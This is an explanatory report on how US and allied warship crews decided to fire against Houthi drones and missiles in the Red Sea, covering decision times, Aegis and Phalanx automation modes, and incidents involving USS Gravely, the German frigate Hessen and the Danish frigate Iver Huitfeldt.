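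Before a ship launches a missile, someone has to warn the crew, because the exhaust can kill anyone standing nearby. On 19 October 2023, Justin Parker, a radar technician aboard Carney, heard the announcement "clear the weatherdecks" in his sleeping quarters. He told the U.S. Navy that he had never heard the phrase before. Immediately afterwards he heard the ship fire missiles and its five-inch gun. If someone is still outside, the captain has to choose between waiting and firing at the risk of killing that sailor. A captain who expects an attack can order everyone inside beforehand.

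After the order to fire, a sailor at the missile console releases the missile, and Aegis sends it toward the point where it should meet the target. The launch can fail. Sam Tangredi of the Naval War College told Defense One that a good captain already knows what to do "when the missile doesn't come out of the box", including how to manoeuvre the ship.

### Checking the result

The radar keeps following the target after the missile reaches it. In the textbook's example, the crew sees the track fall into the sea, and the electronic warfare equipment stops picking up the target's radar. Debris can confuse the picture for a few seconds, while the crew has to decide whether to fire again. If the first missile missed, the target is closer and the crew has to make the next decision faster.

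After a battle in the Red Sea, ships transmitted a record of the whole detect-to-engage sequence, and analysts replied within 48 hours, which helped crews prepare for the next attack. McLane said that ships used to have to return to port before anyone could remove their data tapes and send them to the Navy's laboratory at Dahlgren, Virginia.

### What the captains' figures measure

Officers gave reporters response times that cover different intervals. Commander Justin Smith, captain of USS Mason, told 60 Minutes that his ship could detect a ballistic missile "anywhere from one to two minutes out". Within that time, he had nine to 15 seconds to decide what to do.

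Vice Admiral Brad Cooper gave the same figure of nine to 15 seconds in the broadcast. The interviewer had asked how long a missile took to reach a ship after launch, but Cooper answered with the time the captain had to decide. A viewer could easily have mistaken this for the flight time. At the speed Cooper gave, about 3,000 miles per hour (1,340 metres per second), a missile covers only 12 to 20 km in nine to 15 seconds, but 80 to 160 km in one to two minutes.

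Robertson said that on Carney the process took nine to 20 seconds "from start to finish". His list of checks begins with whether the missile is inbound and ends with whether the deck is clear, so the interval probably runs from detecting the missile to launching the interceptor. McLane, who measured from the Houthi launch, said in Navy Times' *US Navy updating tactics for sensors, weapons based on Houthi attacks* (2024) that the destroyer might have only 60 to 90 seconds before it had to shoot the missile down.

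| Officer | Time | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, USS Mason | 1 to 2 minutes | The crew sees the ballistic missile | The missile would reach the ship |
| Smith and Cooper | 9 to 15 seconds | The captain has the information | The captain decides |
| Robertson, USS Carney | 9 to 20 seconds | The crew detects the missile | The ship fires (probable meaning) |
| McLane | 60 to 90 seconds | The Houthis launch | The ship must shoot the missile down |

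A rough calculation shows how a minute's warning can leave a crew about 20 seconds to act. Suppose a ballistic missile is 60 seconds away at Cooper's speed, or about 80 km, and the captain wants to hit it 20 km from the ship. The missile reaches that point in 45 seconds. An interceptor averaging 900 metres per second needs 22 seconds to get there, which leaves the crew 23 seconds to track the missile, decide and fire. The 20 km and the interceptor's speed are illustrative, and a real missile does not approach in a straight line at constant speed, but the result is close to the top of Robertson's range.

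McLane's figure also covered cruise missiles, which are much slower. A cruise missile flying at 290 metres per second travels 17 to 26 km in 60 to 90 seconds. His figure therefore fits one fired from close by, for example at a ship in the Bab el-Mandeb, where the Yemeni coast is never more than about 30 km away. Officers gave all these round figures from memory or in general terms. The ships' recordings would be more exact, but the Navy does not normally publish them.

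Smith also told 60 Minutes that the Houthis "just have to get it right once". Rear Admiral Fred Pyle similarly said in CSIS's *Operations in the Red Sea* that crews had to be right every time. That means stopping every missile without hitting a friendly aircraft.

### A worked example with the radar horizon

The radar-horizon formula gives a similar estimate for low-flying weapons: d = 4.12 × (√h1 + √h2) km, where h1 and h2 are the heights of the radar and the target in metres. For a radar at 16 metres and a cruise missile at 4 metres, d = 4.12 × (4 + 2), or about 25 km. For a drone at 100 metres, it is 4.12 × (4 + 10), or about 58 km. The table compares the missile and the drone, assuming an interceptor averaging 900 metres per second must hit each one 10 km from the ship. All the inputs are illustrative.

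| | Cruise missile | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 4 m | 100 m |
| Speed | 290 m/s | 50 m/s |
| Distance at first detection | 25 km | 58 km |
| Time until it reaches the ship | 85 seconds | 19 minutes |
| Time until it is 10 km away | 51 seconds | 16 minutes |
| Interceptor's flight to 10 km | 11 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Time the crew has before it must fire | 40 seconds | Nearly 16 minutes |

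The crew has 40 seconds from the cruise missile's first radar echo to launch an interceptor. If the watch spends 10 of them deciding whether the echo is clutter, 30 remain for everything else.

Firing early also leaves time for a second shot. If the ship fires 20 seconds after detection, the interceptor meets the cruise missile about 14 km away. If it misses and the crew takes five seconds to notice and fire again, the second interceptor meets the missile just under 10 km away. If the crew uses the full 40 seconds before its first shot, the second interceptor meets the missile about 6 km away.

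The example assumes that a ship depends on its own radar and detects every target as soon as the target clears the horizon. Clutter can delay detection, while an aircraft can provide a track much earlier. An E-2 Hawkeye at 7,500 metres has a radar horizon of about 365 km for an object 4 metres above the water. The National Research Council's *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000) described a Navy system, the cooperative engagement capability, that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft and lets a ship fire at targets it cannot see itself. With such help, a crew might have several minutes to respond to a cruise missile instead of 40 seconds, if an aircraft is in the right place and the data link works.

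### When a captain could call a superior

A ballistic missile leaves no time to ask permission to fire. In nine to 20 seconds, an officer could hardly reach the admiral and describe the missile, let alone wait for an answer. A cruise missile that appears over the ship's own horizon also leaves too little time, because the call would use up most of the 40 seconds and the admiral could not check anything. An admiral who is already listening can still interrupt, but the captain cannot safely wait for that.

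A crew may have more time against cruise missiles it detects farther out. McLane said the first engagements, in October 2023, were against drones and land-attack cruise missiles that the ships shot down at long distance. Anti-ship missiles, which came later, gave crews much less time to react.

A drone that the radar picks up at 58 km leaves the captain nearly 16 minutes, enough time to speak to the admiral, ask the carrier whether it has an aircraft in that position, and perhaps send a helicopter or fighter to look. Information is often the most useful thing a superior can offer, since the captain may already have permission to fire but not know whose aircraft it is. Captains faced that question often. In January 2025, Cooper said that American forces had shot down 480 Houthi drones in 15 months, according to Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red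 Sea combat* (2025).

The extra time disappears if the crew sees the drone late or is slow to recognise it. At 50 metres per second, a drone one mile away is little more than half a minute from the ship, which leaves less time than the cruise missile in the example. A call also distracts an officer who should be watching for other threats. When a surveillance drone appears, the missile it is helping to aim may be only five minutes behind.

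### Stockdale and Spruance, November 2024

On the morning of 11 November 2024, the Houthis attacked the destroyers USS Stockdale and USS Spruance as they headed south through the Bab el-Mandeb. CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Strikes Houthi Facilities and Weapons Systems* (2024) lists eight one-way attack drones, five anti-ship ballistic missiles and four anti-ship cruise missiles. The day before that release, the Pentagon's spokesman had mentioned three cruise missiles rather than four, as Casey reported in *Pentagon says Houthi attacks caused no damage to U.S. Navy warships* (2024). The two destroyers, helped by Air Force and Navy aircraft, defeated the attack without damage or injuries.

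McLane credited Spruance alone with engaging three ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles and seven drones. That is 13 of the 17 weapons CENTCOM counted, though more than one defender may have fired at the same weapon. He added that the Houthis had fired the ballistic missiles on a depressed trajectory, a lower and flatter path than usual, which can shorten the flight and therefore the warning time.

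The Navy has not published a timeline, so it is unclear how many of the weapons were in the air together. If the four cruise missiles had come over the horizon at the same moment, with the heights and speeds in the worked example, the crew would have had 40 seconds to deal with all of them. If the captain had spent nine seconds on each in turn, the fourth decision would have come after 36 seconds, just in time. At 12 seconds each, the fourth decision would have come too late, and at 15 seconds each, both the third and fourth would have.

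At 15 seconds each, the five ballistic missiles would have added 75 seconds of decisions to the queue, more than the one minute's warning at the lower end of Smith's range. The drones would have allowed more time, but the watch would have had to keep checking them while dealing with the missiles.

Targets can also have to wait for the ship's equipment. Most versions of the SM-2 home on the reflection of a radar beam that the ship points at the target in the last seconds of flight. A destroyer has three radars for this. It can have more than three missiles in the air, but it has to space out their arrivals so that a beam is free for each. The gun also needs reloading. According to McLane, after USS O'Kane fired its five-inch gun to protect a merchant convoy from drones, off-watch sailors spent the early hours of the morning carrying up shells to refill it.

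Crews can make some decisions in parallel. The captain can leave some targets to the TAO, the two destroyers can divide the attack between them, and fighters can take the drones. But the ships then have to agree on which of them fires at each target, and the watch has to identify the fighters as well. Commander Matt Adams, Spruance's captain, said his crew had identified threats, controlled aircraft and fired missiles, according to U.S. 3rd Fleet's *USS Spruance Returns Home after Five-Month Deployment to 5th and 7th Fleet* (2024).

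The crews did much of their preparation before the attack. Cooper, who was aboard Stockdale, said that the crew had adjusted the ship's radar and tactics at least three times in the last six to nine hours before the attack, using analysis from specialists in San Diego. McLane said that Adams had put his crew through "endless drills". He also said that Spruance's sailors did not want to hand over their stations when their watch ended, and came back to check on those who had relieved them. McLane admired this, though tired sailors are more likely to misread a track.

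The captain can shorten the queue most quickly by giving one order for a whole group of tracks, which saves the seconds that separate decisions would have taken. But if the group includes a friendly fighter with the wrong label, the order covers the fighter as well.

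## What the combat systems did without a human order

A captain can save even more time by making the decision to fire before any target appears. Aegis and the Phalanx gun both have an automatic mode for this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists both among the weapons with autonomous functions that the United States and other countries have fielded for decades. CNA's *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting* adds that an operator supervises both systems while they defend the ship. Both also have settings in which they don't fire until a person acts.

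### From manual firing to automatic engagement

Crews control the automation in Aegis with doctrine statements, which are rules that pair conditions with an action. A hypothetical rule might cover every track that flies below 100 metres at more than 500 knots, heads for the ship and has no friendly identification. The action might be to alert the watch, prepare an engagement or launch a missile. A Navy specification, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes people entering doctrine to "adjust and select automated system reactions".

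Davidovic (2022) explained in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* how a commander can combine such rules. Aegis has four levels of automation, and the commander can choose a different one for each kind of expected threat. A crew could therefore leave cruise missiles to the computers while a person decides whether to fire at each aircraft. Phalanx is simpler and has two main modes.

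| Setting | What a person decides | When | How a person can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, manual | The target, the weapon and the launch | During the attack | Withhold the order, or destroy the missile in flight |
| Aegis, semi-automatic | Whether to launch, once Aegis has worked out how to hit the target | During the attack | As above |
| Aegis, Auto SM | Whether to launch, once Aegis has carried out more of the steps | During the attack | As above |
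| Aegis, Auto-Special | The criteria, and when to switch the mode on | Before the launch, often before the attack | Turn the firing key off, or destroy the missile in flight |
| Phalanx, manual | Whether to fire at the target that Phalanx recommends | In the last seconds | Withhold the command |
| Phalanx, automatic | Whether to switch the mode on | Before the attack | Override the gun so that it disengages |

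Manual mode leaves less to the operator on Phalanx than on Aegis. The gun's radar and computer find the target and assess the threat in both automatic and manual modes, and in manual mode the operator only gives the command to fire.

Automatic launch also depends on a physical key that enables or disables the ship's missiles. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) describes a demonstration by Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Navy's Aegis training centre. He had a crew use Auto-Special against a simulated threat. An officer turned the key to green, and Aegis fired almost immediately. The tactical action officer (TAO) turned the key back to red as soon as the missile launched. On the last run, Galluch ordered the crew to abort after launch, and they destroyed their own simulated missile in flight.

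The crew in this drill expected a single target and used the automatic mode for only a few seconds at a time, with a hand on the key throughout. In a mass attack, the mode might have to stay on much longer, and the crew would have to notice one wrong launch among several correct ones.

An old Navy training slide, FAS's *Weapon Posture 1*, shows the same separation between automation and permission to fire. In this posture, the firing devices are installed and the system may track and engage automatically "at command discretion". According to a note on the slide, the crew still cannot fire until an operator takes further steps.

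### Approving what the machine recommends

The settings in the middle of the table combine fast computers with a final human decision. The value of that decision depends on how much time and information the person has. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, distinguished five levels of human control, from people deliberating about each target to weapons that attack without human involvement. They argued that two of these levels can merge in air defence. A system may formally need approval before it fires, but when it works at machine speed, the operator in effect has only a short time to object.

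On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its crew. The battery's computers had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery was in a semi-automatic mode and could not fire without human approval, but the operator accepted the wrong classification, according to Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (CNAS, 2016). The identification friend or foe (IFF) system should have prevented this, but a Defense Science Board task force found that it had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises.

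People can also make mistakes when their equipment has the right information. In July 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes, during a gun battle with Iranian boats, mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter. The captain ordered the shot, which killed all 290 people aboard. The airliner was flying its normal route and replying on IFF, so Scharre argued that Aegis with well-written doctrine would not have fired and that more automation might have helped the crew.

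An automated IFF check might have saved the airliner, because the airliner's transponder was working and the check would still have worked while the crew was overloaded in a gun battle. It would not have helped the Tornado, whose IFF identification was missing. Automation can correct for an overloaded crew, but if the crew and the computer rely on the same faulty IFF, both can make the same mistake.

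A captain in the Red Sea who had nine seconds to approve a shot at a ballistic missile was better placed than that Patriot operator, because the missile's speed and height were strong evidence of what it was, however the system labelled it. With a slower track, the captain depended much more on the label, and approval without checking the recommendation added little protection.

### What is known about the modes used in the Red Sea

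The U.S. Navy has not published the doctrine statements its ships used in the Red Sea, or said which engagements, if any, were automatic. Central Command's announcements usually gave the number and type of weapons shot down, and sometimes the ship. In a general description of Aegis for the public, the Navy writes that operators select a weapon and the system calculates the timing and the point of interception. The description does not cover how any ship was set up in 2024.

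Officers' remarks and a 60 Minutes report also fit a setting in which Aegis prepares the engagement and a person orders the launch. In the broadcast, transcribed by Rev, Commander Justin Smith of USS Mason described his nine to 15 seconds as time for him to decide what to do. The interviewer reported that the decision to fire a Standard Missile is made in the combat information center (CIC). Commander Jeremy Robertson of USS Carney stressed his confidence in the officers who might have to fire before he reached the CIC.

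Smith described what a captain does when a ballistic missile appears, but he did not mention the combat system's mode, so his account does not rule out automatic fire. A ship could have had Auto-Special ready for one kind of missile while its captain decided about everything else. Captains also had a reason to want automatic fire, since they might not have time to decide separately about each missile in a group.

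Captains had good reason to keep automatic launch off for slower tracks, which might be friendly aircraft. They therefore probably left decisions about slow or doubtful tracks to a person and reserved any automatic launches for fast missiles. This is an inference from the equipment and the traffic, because the captains' battle orders, which would settle the question, are secret.

Crews can test their rules before relying on them. According to Scharre, an Aegis ship arriving in a new area operates for a time with its radar on and its doctrine enabled but its weapons disabled. If a rule selects an airliner as a target, the crew can correct the rule before anyone is hurt. Scharre pointed out that this tests the rules only against peacetime traffic. A crew could not have learned from a quiet week in the Red Sea how its rules would handle a drone attack while fighters were returning to the carrier.

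He also credited Aegis crews with an excellent safety record. When he wrote, nearly 30 years had passed since Vincennes without a similar accident. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the Patriot shootdowns for the Army, attributed the record partly to expensive training and daily practice with the system at sea. But almost all of that experience was in peacetime, and Hawley warned that "what nails you is the unexpected and the surprises".

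### USS Gravely, 30 January 2024

The Red Sea engagement that raised the most questions about automatic fire took place at about 11:30 p.m. Yemeni time on 30 January 2024. CENTCOM (2024) announced that the Houthis had fired one anti-ship cruise missile toward the Red Sea, that the destroyer USS Gravely had shot it down, and that there were no injuries or damage. The announcement did not mention the distance or the weapon Gravely used. According to *Danger for Sailors Grows as Houthi Missile Gets Within 1 Mile* (2024), the announcement seemed routine because destroyers had fought more than 40 engagements off Yemen since October.

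The next day, four American officials gave a more alarming account in CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. The missile had come within a mile of Gravely, closer than any earlier Houthi attack on an American warship. Gravely had destroyed it with its Phalanx gun, a close-in weapon system (CIWS) that no American ship had needed against a Houthi missile before in the campaign. Destroyers had intercepted earlier missiles at eight miles or more.

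A senior defence official then confirmed the use of the gun to Ziezulewicz but put the distance at within a nautical mile (about 1.85 km, compared with 1.6 km for an ordinary mile). Both distances are close to Phalanx's effective range of about 1.5 km. Its bullets take roughly a second and a half to travel that far, and a cruise missile flying at 290 metres per second covers more than 400 metres in that time. To hit the missile at 1.5 km, the gun therefore has to open fire when the missile is just under 2 km away. The officials' figure could be the missile's distance either when the gun opened fire or when the gun destroyed it.

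At that speed, the missile was about six seconds from the ship when it was a nautical mile away. It had taken nearly 40 seconds to get there from eight miles out, where destroyers had stopped earlier missiles. Gravely also carried longer-range missiles, a five-inch gun and jammers, and it remains unexplained why these did not stop the missile. TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* called the news very unsettling for this reason. The official who spoke to Ziezulewicz declined to say why the other defences had not stopped it, but denied that the attack had been more sophisticated than earlier ones.

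Several explanations fit these facts. The crew may have fired longer-range missiles that missed or failed. The radar may have picked up the missile late because it flew low or clutter hid it. The crew may have held fire to check the track, or because a friendly aircraft or merchant ship was in the way. The missile may have been flying toward something else until it turned. According to The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer* (2024), Central Command did not say whether Gravely was the target.

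In May 2024, Tom Karako of CSIS raised the use of CIWS with Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, the Navy's director of surface warfare. Pyle said he could speak about layered defence "in general", and explained that if one layer fails, another is behind it. If Gravely's crew had already fired other weapons and missed, the gun was the last layer of a defence that people had ordered. If they had not fired anything, they had either detected the missile late or were still unsure about it, and the gun was the only defence left.

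The gun's mode matters most if the crew had fired nothing else. In automatic mode, Phalanx could have destroyed a missile that nobody in the CIC had recognised. In manual mode, an operator had to see the recommendation to fire and press the button. If that took two seconds, the missile came almost 600 metres closer, more than a third of the gun's effective range. An operator who was already waiting for the missile could still have fired in time.

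The officials' published remarks do not establish which mode Gravely used. CNN's description of CIWS as "an automated machine gun" refers to the type of weapon, not its setting that night. Automatic mode seems more likely because the crew had so little time. Even so, the case is weak evidence for automatic defence because it is a single success under unknown conditions.

The general case for automatic fire is stronger at such short range. Friendly aircraft seldom fly low and fast toward a warship from a mile away, so the criteria can be narrow, and a person has almost no time to improve the decision. But Phalanx selects targets by their radar measurements and does not check IFF. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx in automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, strips that reflect radar, to decoy an Iraqi missile. Phalanx fired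 at the chaff, and four rounds hit Missouri. An operator can override the gun but may not have time to react before a mistaken burst ends.

### Advice from analysts ashore

The specialists in the United States who studied the ships' recordings also advised crews on how to set up their equipment. Pyle told CSIS that the ships had received this advice well, though some people might compare it to having someone 5,000 miles away read their homework. The specialists might tell a crew that an engagement had been "spot on", or suggest "how you might want to tweak your next engagement". They also passed the lessons to ships preparing to deploy.

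Robertson, who commanded Carney, also described this help. Fabey, in *US destroyer commanding officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations*, reported that the crew consulted tactics instructors from the Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center in San Diego and analysts from the Navy's Corona Division, which independently assesses how well weapons and sensors work. The crew sent data while the ship was operating, and the instructors and analysts checked Aegis's performance and configuration. Robertson said that even the difference between morning and evening could affect the system.

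Changing atmospheric conditions are one reason that advice on radar settings and missile doctrine is far more useful within hours than in a report after the deployment. Temperature and humidity bend radar beams, sometimes so strongly that the radar detects objects well past the normal horizon or misses objects within it. Filipoff wrote in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* that weather and sea conditions can change the detection range of the main Aegis radar three- or fourfold. They therefore also affect how a crew should configure the radar and which missile doctrine it should select, and settings that worked at dawn may be poor by nightfall.

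A small change in settings can greatly reduce the time a crew has to decide whether to fire. In the earlier example, the crew had 40 seconds to launch an interceptor after a cruise missile came over the horizon at 25 km. If poor settings delay detection until the missile is 18 km away, the crew has 16 seconds. The captain's authority is unchanged, but there may be no time to check a doubtful label.

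More sensitive radar settings carry a different risk because they can pick up more clutter, such as the "leaders" that a former destroyer captain described to Ziezulewicz. Watchstanders can wait for a leader to vanish, but an automatic rule based only on speed and course might launch a missile at it. Changing the radar settings can therefore change what the ship fires at automatically, even if the firing criteria stay the same.

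In the account Defense One reported, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper did not say who approved the adjustments aboard USS Stockdale in November 2024. Cooper, Robertson and Pyle all described specialists advising and sailors making the changes. The captain is responsible for the ship, so the captain, or an officer acting under the captain's orders, probably approved them. Fleet commanders may have had to agree to some changes in tactics, but these officers did not describe this. The crew could not rewrite the Aegis software itself, parts of which the Navy repaired after December 2024.

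Cooper called the help a "game-changer". He also praised Maven, a Pentagon system that combines data from many sensors on one display. He said commanders used it every day, and sometimes every hour. He credited it with improving their picture of the area, but not with choosing targets for the ships. Sam Tangredi of the Naval War College warned of problems in fighting from "tightly coupled" networks, in which trouble in one part quickly spreads to others.

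Shared advice can also spread a mistake. In his CNAS report, Scharre argued that people tend to make different errors, while copies of one automated system can all fail in the same way. Captains' errors vary less when they follow the same recommendation. If the recommended settings hide a certain kind of low-flying drone, every ship that adopts them may miss it. But without the advice, each crew would have to discover the problem for itself, possibly under attack.

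Tactics changed as well as settings. In June 2024, officers told Janes that they were using the carrier Eisenhower's aircraft and "non-kinetic" means, such as jamming, against more of the drones. The change came after lawmakers complained about the cost of firing Standard Missiles at drones. A pilot can often see what a ship's crew knows only as a track, so the change could prevent some mistakes. But it also put more American aircraft in the air among the drones, and the watch in each CIC had to tell the two apart.

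## How allied navies delegated the decision

Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Denmark also sent air-defence ships to the Red Sea, where their captains faced the same drones and missiles as the Americans. All five governments keep their rules of engagement secret. The public evidence consists of mandates, ministers' announcements of successful shots, and the inquiries held after a German frigate fired on an American drone and after a Danish frigate's weapons failed during an attack.

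### First shots on national authority

British, French and Italian captains all fired their first shots on their own country's authority. On the evening of 9 December 2023, the French frigate Languedoc used Aster 15 missiles to shoot down two drones, two hours apart, about 110 km off the Yemeni coast. The French armed forces ministry said that the drones had been flying toward the frigate and that it had fired in self-defence. Two days later, Languedoc destroyed a drone threatening the Norwegian tanker Strinda.

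On the night of 15 to 16 December 2023, the British destroyer HMS Diamond shot down a drone with one Aster missile from its Sea Viper system. Grant Shapps, then defence secretary, said the drone had been targeting merchant shipping, so the captain was defending more than the ship. Diamond then joined Operation Prosperity Guardian, shot down seven drones in the mass attack of 9 January 2024, and destroyed a ballistic missile on 24 April while protecting a merchant ship. British captains follow rules approved in London even when they sail with a coalition.

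France had said its ships would not operate under American command. The War Zone's *German Frigate Mistakenly Fires On MQ-9, Downs Two Houthi Drones* suggested that such strains may have helped bring about the European Union's separate mission, Operation Aspides. In early March 2024, the German naval magazine marineforum reported in *"Hesse" on fire* that France, Italy and Spain were directing their ships in the area from their own capitals.

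The Italian destroyer Caio Duilio arrived in a national surveillance role, although it is usually counted as part of Aspides, the EU mission. The Italian parliament was not due to take up that mission until 5 March. On 2 March the ship shot down a drone about 6 km away, reportedly with a 76 mm gun. Italy's defence ministry cited self-defence, and did so again on 12 March after the ship had shot down two more drones.

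The three governments' announcements gave distances and weapons but no decision times. The distances set an upper limit on how long each captain could have had. A drone flying at 50 metres per second needs more than half an hour to cover the 110 km from the coast to Languedoc, though the frigate's radar would have detected a low one only for the last part of the flight. The drone approaching Caio Duilio was 6 km away, a minute and a half to two minutes from the ship. Neither captain had as little time as an American destroyer captain with nine seconds to decide about a ballistic missile, though Diamond's captain may have had that little in April.

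| Ship | Who directed it | Basis for firing | Target and weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languedoc (France) | Paris | Self-defence | Two drones, 9 December 2023; Aster 15 |
| HMS Diamond (Britain) | London | Defence of merchant shipping under national rules | One drone, 15 to 16 December 2023; Sea Viper |
| Hessen (Germany) | The EU operation, within limits set by the German parliament | Aspides rules of engagement | American Reaper drone, February 2024; two SM-2s, both missed |
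| Caio Duilio (Italy) | Rome | Self-defence | One drone, 2 March 2024; reportedly a 76 mm gun |
| Iver Huitfeldt (Denmark) | Copenhagen, as part of Prosperity Guardian | National rules | Four drones, 9 March 2024; Sea Sparrow missiles and guns |

### What the Aspides mandate allowed

EU governments set up Aspides through *Council Decision (CFSP) 2024/583*, adopted on 8 February 2024. The operation was to "remain defensive in nature". Its ships may defend themselves or third-party vessels against an "imminent or ongoing attack", within the limits of necessity and proportionality. The word "imminent" means that a captain does not have to wait for the first hit, contrary to some accounts of the mission, which held that its ships could fire only after the Houthis had attacked.

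The EU mandate is narrower than American policy in that it gives the mission no role in striking launchers in Yemen. It is arguably broader on foreign merchant ships. An American captain needs permission from Washington to defend a Panamanian-flagged tanker, whereas the text that created the EU mission allows it in principle to defend merchant ships of any flag, and leaves the conditions to the rules of engagement.

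The Council approves those rules, and it authorised the Political and Security Committee, a body of ambassadors from the member states, to amend them. According to the Council, the committee agreed on 14 February that the operation plan and the rules should be approved. Aspides began five days later under a Greek commodore, with headquarters in Larissa. Individual countries then added conditions. The German government's motion to parliament, *Beteiligung bewaffneter deutscher Streitkräfte an der durch die Europäische Union geführten Operation* (2024), barred German forces from using force to protect ships in the Strait of Hormuz and the Persian Gulf, both of which are within the EU's area of operation.

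Elsewhere in the area, the motion allowed German forces to use military force to carry out their tasks, to protect themselves and other Aspides units, and to help others in an emergency. It left the right of individual self-defence untouched. The motion based the defence of ships on the right to repel a "present" unlawful attack. German lawyers usually take "present" to include an attack that is about to begin, so the term is closer to the EU's "imminent" than it looks.

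All these layers determine who may write the rules. Once the rules were approved, the decision to fire was made aboard the ship, much as it was on an American destroyer, and the captain did not have to consult Larissa or Berlin about each drone.

### Hessen and the American Reaper

The German frigate Hessen left Wilhelmshaven on 8 February 2024 so that it could start operations as soon as the Bundestag gave it permission to fight, which it did on 23 February. On the evening of 26 February, according to the German defence ministry, the frigate fired two SM-2 missiles at an aircraft that turned out to be an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large propeller-driven drone used for surveillance and strikes. Other accounts give dates from 24 to 27 February, all within days of the ship's arrival.

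The Reaper was hard to identify because its transponder was switched off, so it could not answer an IFF query. Allied operations centres also had no information about it, according to a German official cited in B2's *German dumpling in the Red Sea. An American drone targeted* (2024). This may have been because the drone was on an American counterterrorism mission unconnected with protecting shipping, according to a Der Spiegel account reported in DW's *German navy almost shot down US drone over Red Sea* (2024). If so, its operators had little reason to tell a newly arrived EU frigate where it was.

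Hessen was outside the command and communications structure of Prosperity Guardian, as The Maritime Executive noted in *German Navy Tried to Shoot Down an American Drone Over the Red Sea*, and this made matters worse. In certain operations, marineforum hinted, American ships do not share their Link picture with allies outside the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If that is right, an aircraft could have been marked as friendly on an American destroyer's screens and as unknown on Hessen's.

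The crew tried to identify the drone before firing. Nobody answered the standard identification call, and the crew learned nothing useful from allied ships and aircraft in the area. Vice Admiral Jan Christian Kaack, the head of the German Navy, said the decision to fire also followed "consultation with command", though he did not say which command. The captain then ordered the launch, with 15 merchant ships nearby that the drone might have threatened.

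Officials gave two accounts of how Hessen contacted the allies. The ministry's spokesman, Michael Stempfle, said the crew had asked them a question. A briefing to parliament, quoted by marineforum, described Hessen as "informing" the allies about the drone and starting its defensive measures. The captain would have to wait for an answer to a question before firing, but could go ahead after an announcement unless someone objected. If Hessen's message was closer to an announcement, it had the same weakness as command by negation, because silence did not necessarily mean agreement.

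The crew identified the drone by elimination. It gave no friendly reply and no ally claimed it, so they concluded it was probably Houthi. This reasoning works only if everyone who might own the aircraft has been asked and would answer. The drone was a Reaper, and whoever was flying it either never received the question or did not reply in time.

Other evidence suggested that the drone was not hostile, or at least did not indicate an attack. It was passing Hessen, not heading for it, and marineforum put its speed at less than 500 km/h. If its speed was near that figure, it was flying about twice as fast as a Houthi attack drone and half as fast as a cruise missile. It could still have been a Houthi surveillance drone. Kaack said that the drone had been clearly classified as hostile, while Stempfle said that it had been unclear whether it could be dangerous. Both may be right about different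 moments, in which case the failed inquiries were part of the reason an unknown drone was classified as hostile.

### Why the missiles missed, and what Berlin said

According to the briefing to parliament, the cause was a technical error in one of Hessen's radar systems, which the crew quickly found and corrected. marineforum added that the SM-2 was designed mainly for fast bombers and missiles flying straight at the ship, and is less likely to hit a slow target crossing at a distance. It also reported an error in the fire-control solution, the calculation that directs the missile to the target. These explanations are compatible, since a calculation error is more likely to cause a miss when the target's path already makes it hard to hit.

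In Hessen's next engagement, on the evening of 27 February, two Houthi drones approached from Yemen within about 20 minutes of each other. According to marineforum, which dates the engagement a day earlier, Hessen probably fired an Evolved Sea Sparrow Missile at the first drone and missed. The crew shot that drone down with the 76 mm gun and the second with a Rolling Airframe Missile, a short-range weapon. Both hits came at close range, after the ship's longer-range missiles had failed against an American drone in the previous engagement.

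An American defence official told Sprenger (2024), in *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate*, that the Reaper was undamaged and had continued its mission, and that Central Command was working with the EU to investigate. Boris Pistorius, the German defence minister, said that Hessen had opened fire after attempts to identify the drone failed. According to Stempfle, it became clear only afterwards that the drone was not hostile. Kaack said that the crew had followed the procedure in the manual and that he would have acted exactly as the captain did.

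Kaack's defence is plausible as a judgement on the captain, who followed the rules with the information he had. The rules themselves are harder to defend, because the crew did everything the procedure required and still fired on an ally. The missiles missed only because of a faulty radar. According to the briefing to parliament, there were no shortcomings in the weapon system's chain of command. If so, the fault lay in the information that reached it.

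Consultation did not prevent the error because the people consulted did not know about the Reaper either. EU governments had foreseen part of the problem, and their decision of 8 February allowed Aspides to exchange secret information with Prosperity Guardian, but only under arrangements between the EU's foreign policy chief and the authorities in charge of Prosperity Guardian. The Reaper was reportedly not working for Prosperity Guardian. B2's correspondent, Nicolas Gros-Verheyde, concluded that coordination between NATO allies was not at its best, even though their ships regularly train together.

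Commander Volker Kübsch, Hessen's captain, said little in public about the decision. In an interview with Schlüter, *Only the highest standards are good enough!* (2024), he said that leading questions about the American drone had tested his resilience.

### Iver Huitfeldt's weapons fail

Early on 9 March 2024, two weeks after Hessen's mistake, the Danish frigate Iver Huitfeldt shot down four drones in just under an hour in the southern Red Sea. Unlike Hessen's captain, the Danish captain knew what he was shooting at, but his weapons malfunctioned. The frigate was part of Prosperity Guardian, though the Danish operations staff kept operational control and the naval command in Denmark directed its tactical use.

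According to the Danish Defence Command's unclassified review, *Redegørelse (uklassificeret udgave)* (2024), one of the ship's two launcher systems developed a fault after firing the first Evolved Sea Sparrow missile. The fault spread to the other launcher after the crew had fired two more missiles. When the fourth drone appeared, the crew tried to fire again but could not, and they estimated that they were unable to launch a missile for about 30 minutes. A shorter-range 35 mm gun also jammed and did not work again until the fourth drone was down.

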